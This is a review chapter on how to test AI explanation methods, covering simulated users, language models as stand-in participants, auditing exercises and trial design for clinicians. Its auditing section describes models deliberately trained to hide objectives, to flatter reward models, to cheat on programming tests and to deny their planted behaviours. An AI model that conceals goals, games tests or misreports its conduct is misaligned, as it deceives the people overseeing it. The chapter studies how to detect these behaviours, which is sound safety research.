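The human participants came from Prolific, and 156 of the 287 recruits passed the comprehension checks. They diagnosed imaginary aliens, so prior knowledge could not help them. They did the last task under time pressure.

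The simulations had predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven appeared in the full sample of participants, including all three for the forbidden input but none of the five under time pressure. No significant difference went the opposite way. With a median of only ten people per group, the study could easily have missed real effects.

Thirteen of the 17 differences appeared among the better-scoring half of each group. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers selected people by the same scores they were comparing, which left out many of those the explanations had failed to help. They also favoured test questions on which the simulation showed a difference, and invented AI functions to force a trade-off between properties. The study shows that the approach can work under favourable conditions, but not how often it would work with an organisation's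 own model.

A simulation can correctly predict how well people will do with an explanation but be wrong about why. Robust explanations were meant to help people judge changes by showing the AI's general trend, but some participants who saw them did well by ignoring them and working out the pattern from the training examples.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) called for simulations that model how people think. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tried this in *CoAX*. They asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted an AI's output, then built simulated users that followed the students' strategies and could forget earlier cases. They fitted them to the answers of 335 Prolific participants. The simulated users matched individual answers more closely than standard algorithms did, although two standard algorithms did better with attributions on a measure that penalises complexity.

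The fitted strategies suggest why some explanations fail. When explanations showed how much each input mattered but not in which direction, between 22% and 35% of sessions best matched a strategy that ignored the explanation. An algorithm trained only to find the right answer would not reveal this. But the realism depends on data from people, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose topics that did not require experts, who they expect might reason differently.

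### Language models as participants

A language model can read a study's instructions and answer its questions without separate training for each task. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, had seven language models repeat a study of counterfactual and causal explanations. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, though some matched the human results more closely than others. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, extended the approach to five studies and 14 models that can also read images.

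Kenny and colleagues prompt a model to act as a participant in a user study. When the task is to predict people's incomes, the prompt gives five examples with the right answers, then a new person's details. Depending on the group, it may also include an AI's prediction and an explanation. The model is told to reason step by step and give a final answer. Kenny and colleagues repeat this many times for each kind of explanation, rank the explanations by average result, and compare the ranking with the one from the human study.

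They compare rankings because a language model can get the order right even if its scores are wrong. If h₁ and h₂ are people's average scores with two explanations, and e₁ and e₂ are the model's errors in reproducing them, the order is sure to survive when:

|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

In one of the studies, people learning about blood alcohol limits scored 63.6% with counterfactuals and 59.0% without explanations, a gap of 4.6 points. A language model that scored 10 points higher than people with counterfactuals and 12 points higher without explanations would get 73.6% and 71.0%, preserving the order. If it instead scored 15 points higher than people without explanations, it would get 74.0% in that condition and reverse the order.

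The table gives the average rank correlation across the 14 models, where 1 means the same order as in the human study and −1 the reverse.

| Original participants | Language model's task | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | Learn a rule from examples and apply it | 0.71 |
| Non-experts | Predict incomes | 0.67 |
| Non-experts | Rate interest in a recommended film | 0.76 |
| 70 healthcare professionals | Choose data to improve a diabetes model | 0.57 |
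| Non-experts | Rate willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal | 0.51 |

The rule-learning, income and diabetes tasks each compared only three conditions. These can be ordered in six ways, and half of those orders have a correlation of 0.5 or more with the human order, so a model that guessed at random would often look moderately good. Exact matches are more informative. Eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly for rule learning and six did for the diabetes task, while random guessing would produce two or three matches per task. But language models have much in common, so this is weaker evidence than 14 independent tests would be.

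Some of the comparisons also differ from the original experiments. The loan study's materials were unavailable, so Kenny and colleagues used the German credit data and tested only whether models, like people, were less willing to make bigger changes. In the income task, the group without explanations also received no AI prediction, so the result combines the effects of the advice and the explanation, as in the anaesthesia study.

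A more capable language model is not necessarily a better stand-in. Kenny and colleagues left a second prediction task, about people's professions, out of their main results because the models did so well without explanations that there was little room for improvement. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation, 0.88, while the larger GPT-5.5 had 0.71. According to *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), earlier work that repeated classic experiments with language models found a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which the models answered more accurately than people do.

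Models matched the human ranking of methods more often when the human averages were further apart. They are therefore least reliable for choosing between methods that perform similarly, which is where researchers would otherwise need a large and expensive study. Outside explanation research, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users of AI agents with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and concluded that the simulated users were unreliable proxies.

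Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to complement tests with people, not to replace them. *UnexpectedParrots* describes a more modest use, in which a language model simulates 50 people from a chosen population and researchers read its reasoning for signs that different groups would misunderstand a question. This could catch a badly worded question before a study begins, even if the simulated answers are wrong.

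### From information to a better decision

SimEvals can show that an explanation contains useful information, but an analyst at work also has to notice that information in less than a minute, believe it and act on it. The Mechanical Turk workers were only 69% accurate with explanations that let the algorithm be right almost every time, even though they had no other cases waiting. The algorithm also lacks an analyst's knowledge of the merchant.

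An explanation can also fail in a simulation but help real people. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proves that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the case and the model's prediction, because the explanation is computed from those two things. Any benefit to real people comes from helping them use information they could not extract themselves. A powerful algorithm may not need that help, so an explanation that does not improve its decisions may still improve a person's.

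The same paper reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting words at random raised it by about 7. An algorithm would have found no information in the random highlights, but they may have helped people by making them read more carefully.

It also matters whom a simulation is validated against. Chen, Nofshin and Bin Rawshan, each with colleagues, compared their simulations with people who had no professional stake in the task. A simulation that matches crowd workers perfectly will be wrong about professionals wherever the two groups differ, for example in how often they overrule a bad prediction. And if some crowd workers answer with a chatbot, a language model could match their answers without behaving like a person.

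### Checks against professionals

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, compared SimEvals with the follow-up fraud experiment. For each explanation method, they trained an algorithm on 1,000 orders and tested it on the 500 that the analysts had reviewed with that method. They used the same measure, Percent Dollar Regret, for which lower is better:

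| Explanation | Analysts | Simulation | Fraud model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (score only) | 9.2% | 9.7% | 13.3% |
| SHAP | 9.7% | 8.1% | 10.9% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| LIME | 11.6% | 10.3% | 16.4% |

(The analysts' figure for the score alone differs slightly from the published 8.9%, perhaps because the team processed the data differently.)

Like the analysts, the simulation did not do significantly better with any explanation than with the score alone. Martin and colleagues see this as initial evidence for using simulations before a trial. The evidence is quite weak, because two small studies can easily both find no significant difference. The simulation was also no better than the fraud score at predicting which orders the analysts would decline. For orders with LIME, for instance, the simulation's AUC was 0.675 and the fraud score's was 0.695.

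Another possible reason why analysts had the highest regret with LIME is that the batch of orders they reviewed with it was harder. The fraud model itself did worst on that batch, as the last column of the table shows.

The other comparison with professionals used Kenny and colleagues' diabetes task. Results from 12 of the 14 language models correlated positively with the healthcare professionals' results, but the differences between the human groups were small and the models used a simplified version of the original system. In a sample of 420 model responses, 21% contradicted the numbers or rules the model had been given.

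Both checks were retrospective. Nofshin and colleagues made their predictions before testing people, but those people were not experts. For a convincing validation, researchers would publish the simulation's predictions, then randomly assign professionals to different explanations on their real task. They would need to include at least one explanation predicted to help and one predicted not to, since a simulation that always predicted "no benefit" would have been right about the fraud analysts. They would also need to record decision times and how often people caught the AI's mistakes, and to repeat the comparison at a second organisation. None of these teams has run such a trial.

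## Auditing exercises for methods that explain language models

People who want explanations of large language models are often developers or auditors looking for a fault in the model itself, such as a bias against some users or a tendency to flatter them. This differs from the case of a fraud analyst, who reads an explanation to decide about one order. An explanation method is useful for auditing if it helps someone find the fault or understand its cause.

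Many of these methods read the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many features, each with a short description such as "AI regulation". An activation oracle is a second language model that answers questions about the first one's activations. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the calculation into the words they make most likely. Researchers call these white-box tools, while black-box tools use only the text sent to the model and its replies.

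Auditors can also question a language model directly, unlike a fraud score. A white-box tool is therefore worth having only if it reveals something that questioning does not. To test this, researchers have to compare auditors who have the tool with auditors who can only chat with the model, much as the fraud experiments compared explanations with the score alone.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

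In an auditing exercise, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and others try to find it without being told what it is. The best-known example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to please reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, even where the grading was mistaken. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

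*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, and used techniques including sparse autoencoders, data searches and questioning. The fourth team could only send text to the model and did not find the objective.

The exercise showed that people can find a concealed fault with such tools, but it did not show how much the autoencoders contributed. The successful teams had several advantages at once, and searching the training data may have helped them as much as reading the activations. Four teams is also a very small sample, and researchers cannot easily enlarge it because auditors are scarce and cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

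### AuditBench

Later exercises mostly replace the teams with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to admit its behaviour, using one of two methods. Some of the models give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy.

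The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
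|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three black-box tools with varied prompts from a second model | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box, and they worked only when a second model wrote the prompts. The white-box tools gave mixed results that depended on how the researchers had trained the target. This table averages over five of them:

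| Training that planted the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Change in success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Honesty steering lowers these averages. Activation oracles did better, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit overall. But a tool's effect on a particular fault can be much larger than its average effect. On the easiest version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, for example, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Black-box tools performed similarly to the oracle, with 15 successes.

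Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Other agents rarely used a tool they had, or followed false leads from it. Honesty steering, for example, often made models admit to faults they did not have. The crowd workers who judged furniture prices had a similar difficulty with LIME's explanations.

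### When the model explains itself

A white-box tool can look useful just because nobody questioned the model properly. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by deciding in advance how honestly each model would explain its answers. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about ten facts. A rule for buying cars might depend on the year and the horsepower. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false one, and the rest had no training in giving reasons.

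The auditor, a pair of language models, saw ten of a model's answers and had to predict its answers in 90 more cases. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking for their reasons worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave false reasons or none, feature attributions were the best tools, raising accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps the steps of a model's internal calculation, did not reliably help.

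Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy:

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next answer, beyond what the auditor already knows from the ten examples, the model's stated reason and the new case. If I is zero, the tool cannot help. If I is 0.02 (in natural units of information), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The lower limit of zero on the gain holds only for a perfect auditor, who can ignore a useless tool, and the agents in AuditBench could not always do so.

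*Pando* makes the tools' task easier in some ways, since every rule is short and uses at most four of the ten facts. Small gains under these conditions suggest that the tools may not help much with more complicated faults. But the models are much smaller than those that companies release, and a tool that fails on them might do better on a larger model.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults have a known answer, like the Tetris pieces in artificial image datasets, but they may be unusually easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026) tested this with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to mention submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

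How well the white-box tools worked still varied greatly with the training method. Researchers usually add a quirk to a finished model. When Szablewski and colleagues instead mixed it into part of the model's original training, which is more realistic, it was often harder to detect with these tools. Quirks were usually even harder to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. No training method consistently produced the easiest models to audit across quirks and tools, so a high score on one set of models is weak evidence that a tool will work on another.

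The same problem affects planted medical biases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that one white-box tool revealed less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their original conversational quality (correlation −0.40). A model a hospital would consider presumably converses well, so its biases might be among the harder ones to find. But the tool revealed more about racial bias in models that were more accurate at their clinical task.

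In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look through a model's ordinary replies for odd behaviour that nobody had planted, then edit the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 explained a line of code that picks a random number, and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the names had caused most of the errors.

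The researchers then gave a second agent the original conversation and asked whether an edit would change the behaviour. This is counterfactual simulation, the task that Hase and Bansal gave to undergraduates. The researchers counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was 15 points or less.

Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in prose all failed to improve the agent's predictions. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and it didn't change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. Karvonen and several colleagues had helped develop two of the three tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

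Their explanation is that a planted fault often adds something to the activations that doesn't fit the conversation. For example, if a model has a secret word, that word may be active in a conversation that never mentions it. The cause of a natural mistake, however, is usually already in the prompt. The tools reported both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The prose descriptions stated the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

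This is the best evidence so far on natural faults, but it covers only three tools, all of which read activations. The agent could not use methods that alter the activations, because altering them would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens. Their task is a proxy for harder questions that can't be answered by editing the model.

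Some researchers defend white-box tools as a source of ideas that auditors can check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the tools were used this way. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour. Four cases is a small sample, and a tool might still save time by helping auditors choose between guesses, but the result suggests that an exercise should compare a tool's ideas with those a capable model proposes without it.

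### How the exercises differ from an audit

| Exercise | Fault | Auditor | Comparison without the tool | Success means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Planted | Four teams of people | One team with text access only | Finding the objective |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Planted | AI agent | Same agent with chat only | One of ten guesses is right |
| Zhong and colleagues | Planted | AI agent | Same agent with ten examples only | Predicting the model's answers |
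| Szablewski and colleagues | Planted | Language model, or a score with no auditor | Language model with ordinary replies only | Detecting the quirk |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Natural | AI agent | Same agent with the conversation only | Predicting the effect of an edit |

These exercises are more likely than most user studies to include a comparison without the tool, but four of the five had no human auditors. An experienced person might recognise a misleading feature that an agent would pursue, or lose patience with a long list of features that an agent would read. AI agents also carry out real audits, so they are the right participants for testing that use. But the agent in AuditBench was weaker than the best models available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect some of the difficulty in using tools to shrink as agents improve.

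The measures of success also do not account for false alarms. The agent in AuditBench could make nine wrong accusations and still succeed with the tenth. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often a tool leads an auditor to accuse a sound model. An audit is supposed to help a developer decide whether to release a model, fix it or investigate further, and each false alarm takes staff time to investigate.

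### Interpretability in system cards

Developers already use white-box tools on models they release. Anthropic did so in its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that the developer publishes with the model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used the tools to investigate whether the models had unexpressed thoughts, such as recognising that they were being tested or reasoning about how a program would grade their answers.

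In these assessments the model is real, its users are the developer's own staff, and nobody planted the fault. But there is no independent way to check a model's unstated reasoning, and the cards present most of the examples with warnings about how far to trust the tools. The examples show that a developer found the tools informative enough to include in a safety assessment, but not that the readings were correct or that the company would have reached a different decision without them.

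Karvonen and colleagues argue that exercises with known answers are the best available check on such uses. If a tool cannot explain why a model misread a line of code, we have less reason to trust its account of a hidden thought. This argument holds only if the two kinds of question are similar. A tool might be bad at finding the causes of mistakes but good at detecting when a model has recognised that it is being tested.

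### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading developers began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this practice. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some of the worst problems can arise earlier, while the company is still training the model or using it internally. Most auditing exercises have the same limitation, because the auditor receives a finished model.

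On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

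The redactions can be extensive. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

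OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's first assessment at OpenAI looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out each organisation's terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of Goodfire's role.

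| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months, with limits on what they can see | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | A report with possible redactions and no results on internal-only models |
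| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Interpretability researchers using Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently.

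OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls well short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

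These evaluators are real auditors looking for faults that nobody planted. But the arrangements are meant to assess models and safeguards, not to compare explanation methods. The published terms do not include a group that works without a given tool, and if an evaluator finds nothing, there is no answer key to show whether it missed something.

Goodfire's work comes closest to a test of explanation methods in practical use, because OpenAI's researchers will act on what Goodfire finds inside their models. Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work than an independent assessment, but independence matters less for learning whether the tools help. A bigger problem is that OpenAI's researchers might have found the same faults without Goodfire. The two companies could partly check this by recording, for each fault, whether OpenAI's ordinary tests had already caught it and whether anyone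 later confirmed it by other means.

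## What a realistic test bed has to contain

A test bed is a task together with the data, model, users, measures and procedure for trying several explanation methods under the same conditions. Amarasinghe and colleagues list four requirements for testing explanations in public policy: a real task with a measure of success that fits the organisation's goal, people who do that task for a living, real data from the same setting, and a design that isolates what the explanation adds. In their review, they found no study that met all four. A study that did would still face difficult problems, mostly in establishing which decisions were right.

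### The four requirements

The task has to be a decision that somebody really makes, and the metric has to measure what the organisation wants from that decision. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the apartment price experiments meet neither requirement, because nobody was going to use the estimates. The first fraud experiment had a real decision but scored it by accuracy, which ignores the value of each order.

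The participants have to be the people who act on the model's output. Otherwise a study can have an important task and rich data without showing that anybody benefits. Amarasinghe et al. cite Caruana et al. (2015) and Zeng et al. (2017) as examples. Both teams built readable models for real problems but did not test whether the intended users made better decisions with them.

A test bed built on real data should keep the awkward features of the setting, which even a seemingly trivial adjustment can remove. The first fraud experiment used real orders but raised the share of fraudulent ones from about 15% to 50%, a mix the analysts would never see at work.

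The fourth requirement, which Amarasinghe and colleagues call the inference strategy, covers the comparison groups, the sample size and the statistics. A study fails this requirement if it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, as in the anaesthesia study, or if the sample is too small to detect a useful improvement.

Amarasinghe and colleagues rated five studies that met at least one requirement, splitting the first into decision and metric:

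| Study | Real decision | Suitable metric | Real data | Real users | Sound inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues (fraud) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lundberg and colleagues (anaesthesia) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (apartments) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caruana and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

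Some of these ratings are generous. The anaesthesia study measured success by AUC, one of the general-purpose metrics that Amarasinghe and colleagues say a study should go beyond. The "real users" who estimated apartment prices were Mechanical Turk workers. The table also leaves out the follow-up fraud experiment, which several of the same researchers designed to meet every requirement. It came close but had only three analysts.

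### A trial with mental health clinicians

To show what a complete test would look like, Amarasinghe and colleagues outline a trial at a county mental health centre. The centre wants to help people with unmet mental health needs before they return to jail, and it has the staff to reach about 100 people a month. A model estimates the risk that each resident who left jail in the past two years will return within 12 months. Clinicians on the centre's mobile crisis team review the people the model rates as high-risk and choose whom to contact.

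The outline closely resembles a real programme in Johnson County, Kansas, which Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) describe in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*. The county linked records from its jail, ambulances, health department and mental health centre, and from the police in its two largest cities. The records cover almost 1.5 million people, of whom about 8,000 qualify for outreach at any time. When the researchers tested the model on past data, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores returned to jail within a year. In a later field trial, 51% of the highest-risk people in the control group returned within a year. The trial drew on a narrower pool of people, and it overlapped with the pandemic, when monthly jail bookings fell by about 40%.

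The crisis team in Johnson County received lists of people to contact and did not choose among them, so the programme did not test explanations. But it shows that the task, data and staff exist, and that 50% is a plausible starting point for clinicians who can see the score.

Amarasinghe and colleagues' metric is precision, the share of selected people who returned to jail within 12 months. Clinicians would review past cases using only the records available on a certain date, and researchers would then check who returned to jail in the following 12 months. The trial should fix how many people each clinician selects. Someone who picked only the five most obvious cases might have excellent precision but would leave 95 of the month's 100 places empty. If every clinician has to choose 100 people from the same list of 200, higher precision also means missing fewer of the people who returned to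 jail.

Amarasinghe and colleagues propose three arms: clinicians see the data alone, the data and the score, or the data, the score and an explanation. A fourth arm should show a placebo explanation. The table gives invented results for all four:

| What clinicians see | People selected | Returned to jail | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 100 | 42 | 42% |
| Data and score | 100 | 50 | 50% |
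| Data, score and explanation | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Data, score and placebo | 100 | 57 | 57% |

The score adds 8 points and the explanation another 10. Without the second arm, nobody could separate the two.

The placebo would have the same length and layout as the real explanation, but its reasons would be inputs picked at random from the person's record. In this example it produces 7 of the 10 points, so most of the benefit doesn't come from the content of the explanation. Perhaps any list of reasons makes clinicians reread the file. The county could then try something simpler, such as asking clinicians to write down a reason for each choice. Without the placebo arm, the county might pay for a better attribution method that makes little difference.

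The researchers should also time the decisions, since explanations slowed the fraud analysts down. Placebos are easier to justify with past cases than with live ones, because a misleading list can no longer cause anyone to miss out on help.

### How many clinicians the trial needs

Suppose precision is 50% with the score alone, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60% with explanations. By convention, they might ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and a 5% significance level. The number of selected cases needed in each arm is:

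n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385.

Only selected cases count towards this total. If clinicians select half of the people they review, they must review 770 in each arm. In Amarasinghe's follow-up experiment, analysts reviewed 500 orders with the score alone but declined only 17% of them, so precision in that arm was calculated from about 85 orders.

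The formula also assumes that all the decisions are independent, but decisions by the same clinician are not. A perceptive clinician will tend to be right more often in every batch, so a hundredth decision from one person adds less information than a first decision from somebody new. If each clinician selects m cases and the correlation between one clinician's decisions is ρ, the required number of cases grows by a factor of:

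1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 selected cases per clinician and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Each arm then needs about 2,291 selected cases, or 23 clinicians.

| Selected cases per clinician | Growth factor | Selected cases per arm | Clinicians per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 751 | 38 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 2,291 | 23 |
| 200 | 10.95 | 4,216 | 22 |

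A trial with four arms would need 92 clinicians, probably far more than a county crisis team employs. Doubling each clinician's load from 100 to 200 cases would save only one clinician per arm, and the trial would still need at least 20 per arm however many cases each person reviewed.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. If it were 0.01, 8 clinicians per arm would be enough, so a small pilot study to estimate the correlation could save a lot of effort. The size of the expected benefit matters even more. To detect a rise from 50% to 55%, each arm would need 1,562 independent cases, or 93 clinicians at the original correlation. A county might well value five more correct choices a month, but a trial of any practical size could easily miss them.

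### Randomising cases instead of people

When experts are scarce, Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest randomly assigning cases to the arms, as both fraud experiments did. Every clinician works in every arm, with different people's records in each. A perceptive clinician then raises precision in every arm, so most of the difference between clinicians cancels out when researchers compare the arms.

In the best case, this brings the requirement back down to about 385 selected cases per arm, or 1,540 for the four arms. Eight clinicians could produce these cases by reviewing about 385 files each and selecting half of them. At five minutes a file, that would take each clinician about 32 hours.

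The drawback of using eight clinicians is that researchers cannot learn much about whether new staff use explanations differently from experienced ones. They also have weaker grounds for expecting the same result from other clinicians, because an average over eight people may depend heavily on one or two.

Clinicians may also carry what they learn from one arm into another. In Johnson County, more than 80% of the 100 highest-risk people had left jail within the past 60 days, compared with fewer than 10% of everyone else. Recent release would probably appear in many explanations, and clinicians would start to look for it even when they saw no explanation. Results in the score-only arm would then improve, and the explanations would seem less useful than they were. Varying the order of the arms between clinicians evens out the effects of practice and fatigue, but clinicians would still remember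 what they had learned. Only a trial that randomises clinicians can show what happens when someone works with one kind of explanation for months.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

To score decisions, researchers need to know what the right decision was. Often they know this only for cases that someone acted on in the past, a problem known as selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court wants to predict whether defendants will miss their trial or commit another crime if released, but when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody finds out what that person would have done.

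*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as:

Y = Z × Y*

Y* is the true outcome, Z is 1 if past decisions allowed anyone to observe it and 0 if not, and Y is the outcome recorded in the data. When Z is 0, Y is 0 regardless of Y*.

Home inspections for lead show how this can distort a test of explanations. Suppose inspectors choose 100 homes from old records, first with the score alone and then with explanations, and that the city has only ever inspected some of those homes (the figures are invented):

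| | Score alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Homes selected | 100 | 100 |
| Inspected in the past | 90 | 60 |
| Known to have a hazard | 36 | 24 |
| Possible range of precision | 36% to 46% | 24% to 64% |

Explanations appear to reduce precision from 36% to 24% if the researchers count uninspected homes as safe, but precision is 40% with or without them if those homes are left out. The explanations may actually have led inspectors to dozens of hazards that everyone had overlooked.

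Statistical corrections can narrow the range, but they rely on assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives exact results under two conditions. The first is that, among cases with the same records, the decision to act was unrelated to the outcome. This fails if a judge relied on something noticed in court that nobody wrote down. The second is that every kind of case had some chance of either decision, which fails if an agency never inspects newer homes.

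*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes for cases on which experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but if they all make the same mistake, a test bed built this way will penalise any explanation that helps people avoid it.

The outreach trial mostly avoids the problem, because the jail records everyone's bookings whether or not a clinician contacted them. But Rodolfa and colleagues had no data from state prisons or from jails in neighbouring counties. So if someone a clinician selected was jailed in one of those counties, the choice would look like a mistake.

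### Outcomes that past help changed

A second problem is that a correct warning looks like a false alarm if an agency has already acted to prevent the outcome and succeeded. Amarasinghe and colleagues mention a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of dying. Hospitals routinely treated those patients more intensively, and the model had no information about the extra care.

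An outreach programme in Johnson County could easily make some of a clinician's correct predictions look wrong. The programme contacts people with signs of severe mental illness after they leave jail. Batistich, Evans and Phillips studied it in *Reducing Re-Arrests Through Light Touch Mental Health Outreach*. After it started, the share of people who returned to jail within 60 days fell by 7.8 percentage points more among county residents than among non-residents. Suppose a clinician picks 100 people from that period, 60 of whom would have returned to jail without help. If the programme kept 8 of those 60 out, the recorded precision would be 52% rather than 60%, even though the clinician was right about all 60.

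The error matters mainly if it affects some arms more than others, and it may. It would most disadvantage an explanation that was especially good at identifying people who respond to help. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites research on a similar error, in which predictive models underestimate the risk of the high-risk people who would benefit most from an intervention.

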